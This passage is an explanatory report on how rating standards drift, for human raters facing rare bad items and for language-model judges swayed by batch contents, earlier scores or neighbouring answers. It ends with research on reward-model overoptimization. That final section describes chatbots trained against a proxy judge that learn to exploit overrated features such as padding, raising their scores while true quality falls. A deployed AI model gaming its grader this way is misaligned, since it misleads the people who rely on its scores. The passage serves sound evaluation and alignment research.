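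### Replications and an explanation

Other researchers have reproduced the result with colours. The conference paper *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports two experiments in which changing how often blue appeared shifted what people called blue.

The evidence is weaker for judgements of body size. In 2022, Devine and colleagues showed 419 young women computer-generated female bodies and asked whether each was overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women called more average bodies overweight, with a coefficient of 3.85. Clearer Thinking, which replicates published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women and got a coefficient of 0.53, which could easily be chance.

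Clearer Thinking does not regard the failed replication as strong evidence against the effect, because both experiments showed too few bodies that people disagree about. Most of the ambiguous images were in the "overweight" half of the set, and a woman in the changing group saw only about 12 images from that half in her last 200 trials. For one image with a body mass index of about 23, the changing group answered "overweight" 25% of the time in the original study, and the constant group 10%. In the replication, the figures were 16% and 11%. The difference is in the same direction in both studies, but the changing group's figures are based on 80 and 51 presentations, so the shortage of ambiguous images also weakens the original result.

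The effect may be stronger in some people than in others. All of Levari's main participants were students at one university, and *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger, 2026) cites research in which older adults were not susceptible. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), which also looks for the shift in an AI model, cites findings that the shift depends on social context.

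Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, offers an explanation. It treats a judgement as a compromise between two positions:

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

For chatbot answers, R is where an answer falls in the range the rater has seen, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. F is the share of those answers that are better than this one, and w is the weight the rater gives to the range. Suppose an answer is exactly in the middle of the range and w is 0.5. If half of all answers come from the bad half of the range, R, F and J are all 0.5. If that share falls to 6%, F rises to 0.94 and J to 0.72. A rater who rejects every answer with J above 0.6 would then reject an answer they used to accept, without intending to become stricter.

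Levari later applied this theory to his own result in a 2022 paper, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. In the conference paper on colours, the theory predicted the size and speed of the shift, as did a rival, criterion-setting theory, in which the boundary keeps moving towards the average of recent items. The two theories describe different mental processes, but both imply that the boundary depends on the items a rater has seen. If so, the mix of items should matter more than the instructions, as it did in Levari's Study 3.

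### Missing what is rare

Airport screeners and radiologists have the opposite problem. In visual search, such as looking for a gun in an X-rayed bag, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets became rarer and nothing else changed.

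A rater who misses more bad answers may have become worse at telling bad from good, or may simply want more evidence before calling an answer bad. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two numbers. Let H be the share of bad answers that the rater flags (the hit rate) and F the share of acceptable answers that the rater flags wrongly (the false alarm rate). Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

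criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

Here z is the inverse of the function Φ from the threshold model, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the rater tells the two kinds of answer apart. The criterion is the position of the rater's boundary. It is 0 for a neutral rater and positive for one who is reluctant to flag, whom psychologists call conservative. Levari and colleagues did not calculate either number, because both require correct labels and nobody can say objectively which dots are blue.

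Suppose a rater flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of acceptable ones. Sensitivity is then 2.56 and the criterion is 0. Later, when bad answers have become rare, the same rater flags 65% of the bad ones and 1.5% of the acceptable ones. Misses have risen from 10% to 35% because the criterion has moved from 0 to 0.9, while sensitivity is still 2.56.

Real searchers behave much like this rater. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets (1 to 30% of trials) and one with targets in about half of the trials. The criterion was on average 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity barely differed (0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero). The true criterion shift is unlikely to be zero, but it may be smaller than 1.80 because small studies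 tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

People also tend to give up a search sooner when targets are rare. Reading a long answer to find one false statement is a similar search, so part of the danger may be that raters stop reading carefully.

A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should become more reluctant to call an answer bad as bad answers become rare. If 10% of answers are bad, the rater in the example makes 10 errors per 100 answers with the old boundary and about 5 with the new one. But the company may care much more about missing a bad answer than about wasting a reviewer's time on a good one. And if it wants to track quality, it needs a boundary that does not depend on how common bad answers are.

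### What feedback does

Levari's participants never learned whether they were right, whereas in many search experiments people find out after every trial. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference explains the opposite results. When blue dots became rare, people who got feedback called fewer dots blue. People who got no feedback tended to call more dots blue, though this effect was less reliable.

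Feedback may work by drawing raters' attention to their most common kind of error. If half of 100 answers are bad, a rater who misses 10% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones makes five errors of each kind. If only six are bad, the same rater makes about nine false alarms and, on average, less than one miss. The rater learns from feedback that nearly every mistake was a false alarm, and becomes more reluctant to flag answers. A rater without feedback knows only how often they have said "bad", and may conclude that they are saying it too rarely.

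This explanation is hard to reconcile with Levari's Study 2, in which students knew that blue dots would become rarer and still widened the category. A general warning may be too vague to prevent this. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people were told the prevalence at the start of each block of trials and became conservative when it was low, even without feedback.

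Results for medical images are less clear than those for dots. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgements from 803 users of a phone app, who decided whether a skin lesion was a cancer or a harmless mole. With feedback, users were clearly more conservative about calling a lesion a cancer when 20% of the lesions were cancers than when 50% were. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

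The blast-cell study had a similar result. Its 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, while the share of such cells fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more conservative with feedback, the professionals less so than the novices, and neither group shifted significantly without it. In these two studies, withholding feedback removed the extra reluctance but did not reliably widen the category.

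Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe think the clarity of the standard may affect whether a category widens. Categories have widened most reliably for questions such as whether a dot is blue, where people have no clear reference, and less consistently for questions with a more definite answer. No study has compared the two kinds of question systematically. If Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe are right, raters who judge whether an answer is "unhelpful" are more likely to widen the category than raters who check whether it contains a wrong date.

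The 2026 meta-analysis only partly supports the feedback account. Experiments with feedback after every trial showed a larger conservative shift than experiments without feedback, by 0.97 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). But this was one of two significant results among 24 tests of what influences the effect, and chance alone would produce about one. The two groups of experiments may also have differed in ways other than feedback. Summaries given after a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

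If the overall shift in visual search is 1.80 and feedback adds 0.97, experiments without feedback must still average a conservative shift of at least about 0.8. Feedback therefore seems to change the size of the shift in visual search but not its direction. The opposite results of Levari and the search researchers probably depend on the task as well as on feedback.

We should not expect feedback to make raters more discerning either. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults in which feedback reduced bias but did not change sensitivity.

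### Does a crowd cancel the error?

Companies often collect several ratings of each item and take the majority or the average. This removes errors that differ from rater to rater, but not the bias caused by rarity, which pushes all raters in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined how much combining ratings helps, again with blast cells.

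They first reanalysed experiments with students who knew the share of blast cells and got no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. The arithmetic is simple. If each rater independently has a chance p of being right about an item, a majority of three is right with probability

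p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. With a miss rate of 51.1%, a majority of three would miss 51.6% and a majority of seven about 52.4%. At more moderate rates of 25% and above, voting did reduce misses, though the crowd still missed more when blasts were rarer.

The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, the phone app that Wolfe had used, where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Two thirds of the images in each contest were unlabelled, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were gold-standard images, which have known answers. Participants got feedback on the gold-standard images, and their scores on them decided the prizes. The researchers divided 290 people into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of gold-standard images for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and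 the other gave a probability.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, people missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images, whether they answered yes or no or gave probabilities. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image still missed 28% of blasts. With balanced feedback, both individuals and crowds missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. This is good evidence that a company can shift its raters' boundary by choosing which items they get feedback on. But the balanced groups also saw more blasts overall, about 30% of all images instead of 20%, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

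Probabilities helped in another way. A crowd that gives an image a 40% chance of being a blast would lose that information in a yes-or-no vote. Epping and colleagues corrected the probabilities with the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β,

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the gold-standard images. A positive β raises every probability, and α makes the probabilities more or less extreme.

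In the group with 20% blasts in the feedback, correcting each person separately raised the individual miss rate to almost 60%, because one person sees too few gold-standard images for a reliable correction. The crowd's averages were still too low after this step. Among images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters were blasts. When the researchers also corrected the averages, the crowd missed only about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms.

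The errors in the labels largely carried over into AI systems. Image classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels from this condition missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs, which has an interest in showing that its crowds can produce good labels. A chatbot company could use their method only if it had items with known answers.

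### Raters who never saw the old answers

A team's standard can shift even if no member changes their mind. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of researchers treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. As stocks decline, each generation measures the loss from a lower starting point, so the total loss goes unnoticed.

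As a chatbot improves, the baseline rises. Someone who joins the team after a year of progress has never seen the failures that the first raters saw every day, and may call bad an answer that those raters would have found ordinary. The team becomes stricter as staff turn over. As with a change of judge, the company would notice the shift only if old and new raters judged the same answers.

The examples used to train new raters can set where they draw the line between good and bad answers. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, people judged a block of 80 images with feedback. In the next block, they were less ready to report cancer if the first had contained few cancers, and readier if it had contained many. The effect lasted through the next block, even when hours or days separated the two. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect. A company that trains new raters with feedback on last week's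 answers, most of which are good, may therefore teach them to overlook bad answers.

### Running a rating team

The company can add known bad answers to its raters' work. Suppose a rater reads 200 answers a day, of which 12, or 6%, are bad. Raising the share to 20% means adding 35 bad answers, which takes about 18% more reading time. Raising it to 50% means adding 176, which nearly doubles the work. Adding only 35 may not achieve much. In the range-frequency example, a share of 20% lowers J for the middle answer from 0.72 to 0.65, which undoes only about a third of the shift.

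The company can also use the added answers to measure how many bad answers its raters miss, as long as the added answers resemble the chatbot's current failures. If they come from an old version of the chatbot, raters may learn to recognise its style. If they are all blatant failures, raters will catch them wherever they set the boundary between good and bad, so the set should include borderline cases. The company must exclude the added answers when it calculates how many of the chatbot's own answers are bad.

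Raters may not need to see a high share of bad answers all day. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that placed short bursts of search, with many targets and feedback, between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The bursts made people more willing to report a target, and the effect lasted into the stretches that followed.

The company can also control the mix without adding answers, by choosing which real ones its raters see. A judge could pick out suspicious answers to keep the share of bad ones near a target such as 20%. Raters don't have to read more answers, but their ratings now depend on the judge, which may miss whole kinds of failure. The share that raters reject also no longer estimates the chatbot's overall failure rate. If raters see every suspicious answer but only one in ten of the rest, each rejected answer from the rest has to count ten times when estimating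 that rate.

Sending raters the worst 20% of each week's answers would be a mistake, because those answers would become milder as the chatbot improved, and raters could start calling milder answers "bad". The company needs reference labels to keep the share of truly bad answers constant. Reducing that share gradually is unlikely to help, since students' judgments in Levari's Study 4 shifted just as much after a slow fall as after a sudden one.

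Feedback requires reference labels too, and when bad answers are rare it tends to make raters miss more of them. Withholding feedback adds no expense, but a vague category can then widen, and a rater who has misunderstood the criteria may never find out. Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets of known items: one with the same share of bad cases as the real work, to measure how well raters do, and one with a larger share, to provide feedback. Some experimenters have also reduced misses by telling people that they had overlooked targets that did not exist. A company that did this would teach its raters a false standard and risk losing their trust.

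The best choice depends on what the ratings are for. If the main danger is that raters will miss a bad answer, balanced feedback is probably worth the extra false alarms. If the company wants to know whether its chatbot has improved since last year, a steady boundary matters more than a strict one, so the company should use the same feedback and the same mix of answers in the periods it compares.

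## Using a language model as the judge: how surrounding material moves its verdicts

A frozen language-model judge has no memory between prompts. Apart from small numerical noise, the same prompt will produce the same probabilities for each rating next year as it does today. The judge's ratings of the same answer can still change, because the prompt usually contains other material too. It may include other answers, the judge's own earlier verdicts, or the score of a previous draft. In the threshold model, any of these can change the quality the judge perceives, which has the same effect on the ratings as moving the boundaries.

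### Twenty-five items in one prompt

Companies often put many items into one prompt and have the judge return a verdict for each, so that they pay for the grading instructions only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether the verdict on an item depends on the rest of the batch. The study used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating social-media comments for harm, marking students' short science answers against a reference answer, and inferring a customer's star rating from the text of a review. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times.

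The researchers turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment is at least an insult aimed at a person. On harm and short-answer grading, randomly dividing the items into new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 4.2–8.4%, depending on the model and task, so most of the instability came from the batch. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. One small model marked a correct student answer "correct" on its own and in one batch, but "partial" in two other batches. It gave each of these verdicts a probability of at least 85%.

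An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Batching changed it by only −0.033 to +0.010. But two equally accurate sets of verdicts can still disagree often. If each is wrong on 20% of the items and the errors do not overlap, they disagree on 40%.

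AUROC also does not depend on where the boundary lies. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it rated them one at a time and 31% when it rated them in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. A company that switched to batches to save money would see its measured rate of harmful comments fall by more than a third, even though the comments and the judge had not changed.

When a language model judges 25 texts in one prompt, it writes its verdicts one after another, so by the twelfth it has processed all 25 texts and its own first eleven verdicts. To test each influence, Xie and Alanwar edited the models' output partway through. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. The order of the neighbours had the largest effect, but the item's own position and the choice of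 neighbours also mattered. Smaller batches helped only a little. Even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those on single items.

Decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars were much more stable, with only 2.9–3.9% changing, probably because few reviews left much doubt about what the customer thought. But the exact number of stars changed for 16–21% of reviews, so a company that counts only 5-star reviews can't assume its decisions would be as stable.

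### Why small effects change many decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the gap between stable accuracy and unstable decisions with a version of the threshold model. Suppose the scores that a judge perceives follow a bell curve with variance 1 across all items and batches. Most of the variance comes from differences between items, but a share D comes from the context, meaning the rest of the batch and the item's place in it. The scores of one item in two random contexts then have a correlation of 1 − D. If the boundary is at the median, the probability that the two scores fall on opposite sides of it is

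arccos(1 − D)/π ≈ √(2D)/π for small D.

When D is 0.01, this is √0.02/π, or 0.141/3.142, which is about 4.5%. A context that contributes only 1% of the variance therefore changes about one decision in 22. When D is 0.10, the context changes 14.4% of decisions.

The square root appears because variance measures squared distance. When D is 0.01, the context typically moves a score by about 0.1 standard deviations. Items within roughly that distance of the boundary can cross it, and their number grows in proportion to the distance.

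Fewer items lie near a boundary far from the middle, so fewer decisions change there. For a boundary h standard deviations from the mean, the approximation is multiplied by e^(−h²/2). The chatbot company's top boundary was at 1, where this factor is 0.61, so a D of 0.01 changes about 2.7% of decisions. Half of the affected answers gain a 5 and half lose one. The share of 5s stays at 15.9%, but about one in twelve of the answers with a 5 would lose it in a different batch. This hardly affects a monthly average, but it matters more when the company uses individual ratings to decide which answers to review or reward.

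The square root also makes averaging inefficient. Averaging an item's scores over nine independent contexts cuts the variance due to context to a ninth, but still leaves about a third of the changed decisions. Majority voting does worse because it ignores how far each score is from the boundary. Xie and Alanwar had every batch graded in nine different orders and took the majority verdict. This required nine times as much grading, yet 52–60% of the disagreements between two divisions into batches remained. Reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so it can't remove the effect of that selection.

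Taking a majority vote over many different batches also didn't recover the verdicts given to items judged alone. The majority of fifteen random batches still disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8.4–17.8% of decisions, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch, so much of the effect is a consistent shift on particular items. But the single-item verdict isn't always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the two verdicts differed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often than not.

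Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt for anything ambiguous. AI providers make this less expensive by charging less for a long opening passage that many prompts share. Suppose the instructions take up 5,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated text. The instructions then cost as much per item as 500 tokens at the normal price. Without the discount, they would cost as much as 5,000 tokens per item in single-item prompts, or 200 in a batch of 25. The discount applies only if the instructions come before the item.

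Rating one item at a time also helps a company that tracks quality over months, because a frozen judge's verdict on an answer then can't depend on how many of that month's other answers were bad.

### Do AI judges shift when bad items become rare?

In a batch or a running conversation, a judge can see other items. If it uses them, it could in principle show the same shift as humans, who widen a category as it becomes rare. Some evidence supports this. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide from titles and abstracts which studies belonged in a literature review. The experiment covered five reviews, in which 2.9% to 53% of the studies truly belonged, and compared judging one study at a time with judging batches of 20.

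| Share that truly belonged | Change in share included, Llama-3.3-70B | Change in share included, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

When judging studies in batches, Llama included more if suitable ones were rare and far fewer if they were common. Hida and colleagues suggest that it may have been aiming for a middling share of inclusions in each batch. This resembles the human widening, but the evidence is thin. The reviews differed in subject and criteria as well as in prevalence, only one was balanced, and GPT-5-mini hardly moved in three of the five. Stating the true prevalence in the prompt did little, and it changed none of Llama's 6,642 batch decisions.

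Results for harmful sentences look more like the opposite human error, which is to miss rare items. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and between 5% and 50% of the content was harmful. At every length, the models found a smaller proportion of the harmful sentences when those sentences were rarer.

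The same models had flagged too much when they saw one sentence at a time. On a collection in which 38% of sentences were hate speech, Llama flagged 71%. In the lists, the models flagged a share much closer to the true one, but often picked the wrong sentences. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from a higher threshold for flagging and how much from poorer detection. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed also made the models miss more, so the amount of text may have played a part.

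In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor tested directly for the human shift in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step. Their tiny network, with a single memory unit, learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a low and a high category from sequences of five numbers. In the training that most resembled the human experiments, the first 500 numbers came evenly from the whole range, and 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half. The network then did equally well on both categories in a balanced test. In a test with few high numbers, it classified all of the low numbers correctly but only 61% of the high ones. The rare category had narrowed, which is the opposite of the human shift.

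This result is weak evidence about how a prompted judge behaves. The network started with no knowledge and learned from correct labels with a penalty for every error, which tends to favour the common category. A language-model judge already has a notion of "harmful" from its training on text, and it receives no correct labels and does not change its parameters while it rates. It also processes thousands of words at once instead of five numbers. Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex systems might show the human shift.

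A model that judges many items in one conversation works under conditions closer to a human rater's. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes" in some histories and 90% "no" in others. The history changed the probability of a given answer by about five percentage points on average, and the standardised effect was roughly twice as large for items on which the model had been undecided. The effect was as large after five earlier answers as after fifty.

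The direction of the effect is less clear. If judges behaved like Levari's participants, a run of acceptable comments would make them more likely to reject a borderline one. Temkit describes the reverse, a pull towards whichever answer had been more common. But a positive bias score in the paper means a pull towards the history, and the reported average is negative. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of the direction, though it is still good evidence that the history affects verdicts.

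None of these studies repeats Levari's design with a prompted judge in one long conversation, so for now it would be unwise to assume that AI judges either share the human shift or are immune to it.

### Other answers beside the rated one

In a multi-agent system, several AI models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer, and the judge may see the whole discussion, including the other models' answers. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, wanted to separate the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. A model answered a question, saw six responses attributed to named people, and answered again. Judges then rated this final answer from 1 to 5 twice, once with the six responses in view and once without them. Since the answer was identical both times, any difference between the ratings came from the judge.

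The six responses were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when it appeared with correct responses and lower when it appeared with wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. Some judges may treat correct responses nearby as evidence that the answer is good, while others may use them as a tougher standard of comparison, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

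In the threshold model, correct responses lowered Mistral's boundaries and raised those of the other four. If the chatbot company replaced its single chatbot with a group of models that usually discuss a question correctly, a judge like Mistral would exaggerate any improvement and one like GPT-4o would understate it. The average of their scores could look steady and hide both errors.

Extra material can also help a judge separate right answers from wrong ones. Guerra and colleagues had four judges rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the answer key, right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With the key in the prompt, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled. A company therefore has good reason to show the judge a reference answer, provided it does so for every version of the system it compares.

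### Scores from an earlier round

In many systems, an answer that fails goes back for revision and then returns to the judge, sometimes with its old score attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured how that score affects the new rating. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 needed for acceptance. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn this score at random from below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

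Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they could see the earlier score. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, with GPT-4.1 at 0.41. The acceptance rate fell by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. A company that attached old scores would hold revised answers to a higher standard than new ones, and some improved answers would fail again.

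The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 5 a 93% probability when the prompt contained no earlier score. Adding an earlier score of either 1 or 3.9 reduced that probability to almost zero and raised the probability of a 4 to almost 100%. Kapetanovic and colleagues chose this text because it showed a strong effect, and two of the three Llama models they probed showed little or no such change. The prompt also mentioned a revision and the attempt number alongside the score, so that wording may have contributed.

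Instructions did not reliably remove the effect of earlier scores. On a summarisation task, showing GPT-4.1 an earlier score lowered its average rating by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 when the judge was told to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 when it was asked to assess each criterion step by step. The warning to disregard earlier judgements worked better when the task was to sort marketing messages into three compliance categories. Seeing a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. Leaving the earlier score or label out of the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on the task.

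### Why scores bunch when an answer stands alone

Showing the judge only the answer and the criteria keeps other material from shifting the boundary, but it also leaves the judge with nothing to compare the answer with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* examined the consequences with 12 judges and 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. The researchers attribute this to most responses looking strong in isolation. The faults of a fluent, relevant answer are hard to see without a better answer for comparison.

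When a judge's scores bunch together, many pairs tie. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the response GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two in 42.5%, and reversed GPT-4's order in only 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B gave equal scores in 69% of pairs, so it often did not separate a better answer from a worse one. A ten-point scale reduced Llama's ties to 27.1% but raised reversals to 11.7%.

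Judges' scores can also bunch at the middle or bottom of a scale. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models from two families to rate news summaries on five-point scales that started at different numbers. On a scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models favoured 4, the middle rating, while Qwen models favoured 2, the lowest. Qwen models also leaned towards 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where it is the middle rating. Part of the bunching therefore seems to come from a preference for certain digits, regardless of the quality they represent. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the preference was weaker in larger Qwen models.

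The remaining context effects also change more decisions when the answers are closer in quality. Suppose the variance between answers is 0.99 and the context adds 0.01, so that D is 0.01 and 4.5% of decisions change at a boundary in the middle. If the chatbot's answers become more alike and the variance between them falls to 0.24, while the context still adds 0.01, D rises to 0.04 (0.01 out of 0.25). About 9% of decisions then change, even though the judge is no more sensitive to context than before.

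Judges have more information than the single digit they write. Before writing it, a model assigns a probability to every possible rating, and a company with access to these probabilities can use their weighted average:

S = Σ n · P(rating n).

If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, the average, S, is 4.6. Another answer with chances of 90% and 10% gets 4.9. Both would get a 5 if the judge wrote its most likely rating, but their averages differ. In the tests with pairs of responses, such averages matched or beat ordinary ten-point ratings for most judges, raising average accuracy by up to five percentage points.

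The company would have to decide again which average counts as excellent and still keep the prompt the same. For GPT-4.1's creative-writing text, adding the earlier score would have lowered this average from 4.93 to 4.00.

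## Training a model against the score: how the top category fills without better work

A judge that sees one answer at a time, always with the same instructions, can still score it wrongly, for example by giving long or confident answers more credit than they deserve. This error does limited harm while the company only monitors its chatbot. If the company also trains the chatbot on the judge's scores, the features that the judge overrates become more common in the chatbot's answers.

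### A fixed cut-off that asks for less

Let q again be the quality of an answer, and let g measure some feature of it, such as length or a confident tone. Ignoring noise, the grader's score is

s = q + b·g,

where b is how much the grader overvalues the feature. An answer counts as excellent if s is above a fixed cut-off t, which means that

q > t − b·g.

The cut-off on the score stays the same, but the quality an answer needs to get a 5 falls as g rises. Suppose t is 1, b is 0.5, and the original chatbot's answers all have a g of 0. They need a quality above 1 to get a 5, and 15.9% of them do. If training raises g to 1 in every answer, a quality above 0.5 is enough, and 30.9% get a 5 although the answers are no better. Nearly half of the answers that now get a 5 would have got a 4 before.

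The judge is frozen during training, so it still gives the old answers the same scores as before. The boundary has dropped only for the kind of answer the chatbot now writes.

Quality can also fall while the top category fills. Suppose padding an answer lowers its quality by 0.2. Its score still rises by 0.3, so training favours padding. In the end, 24.2% of answers get a 5, but only 11.5% have a quality above 1.

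### How far a score can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then raised the proxy's score using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

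To measure how far this had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence. This is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new policy's answers, where p is the probability of an answer under the new policy and p₀ its probability under the original one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

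Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how fast further optimisation reduces the gain. For illustration, take best-of-n sampling with α at 1 and β at 0.2. The true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and gives a winning answer with a higher proxy score, but the true reward falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

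Random error in the grader can't produce such a peak by itself. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average 0, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s · Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(error)).

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, and one that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. The scores are inflated, but a higher score still indicates a better answer. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, so the proxy's errors must have followed some other pattern, such as overvaluing features that lower quality.

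Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true rewards. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its original version, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy score and its true reward was almost the same.

More preference data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

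√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes ln M, further optimisation brings no more improvement and may do damage. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles ln M, so the achievable gain grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, and the best draw improves very slowly as their number grows. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward, the formula fitted closely. The theory assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. It doesn't cover collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which is one of the main remedies.

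Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's preferences, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true reward. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

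### Judges that reason before they score

A stronger judge might be harder to game. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen a judge in two ways, by making it larger and by having it write out its reasoning before scoring. A large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained three chatbots against the small judges and had the reference judge rate the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

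When the small judge did not reason, most of the chatbots eventually got its top score of 9. The reference judge's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

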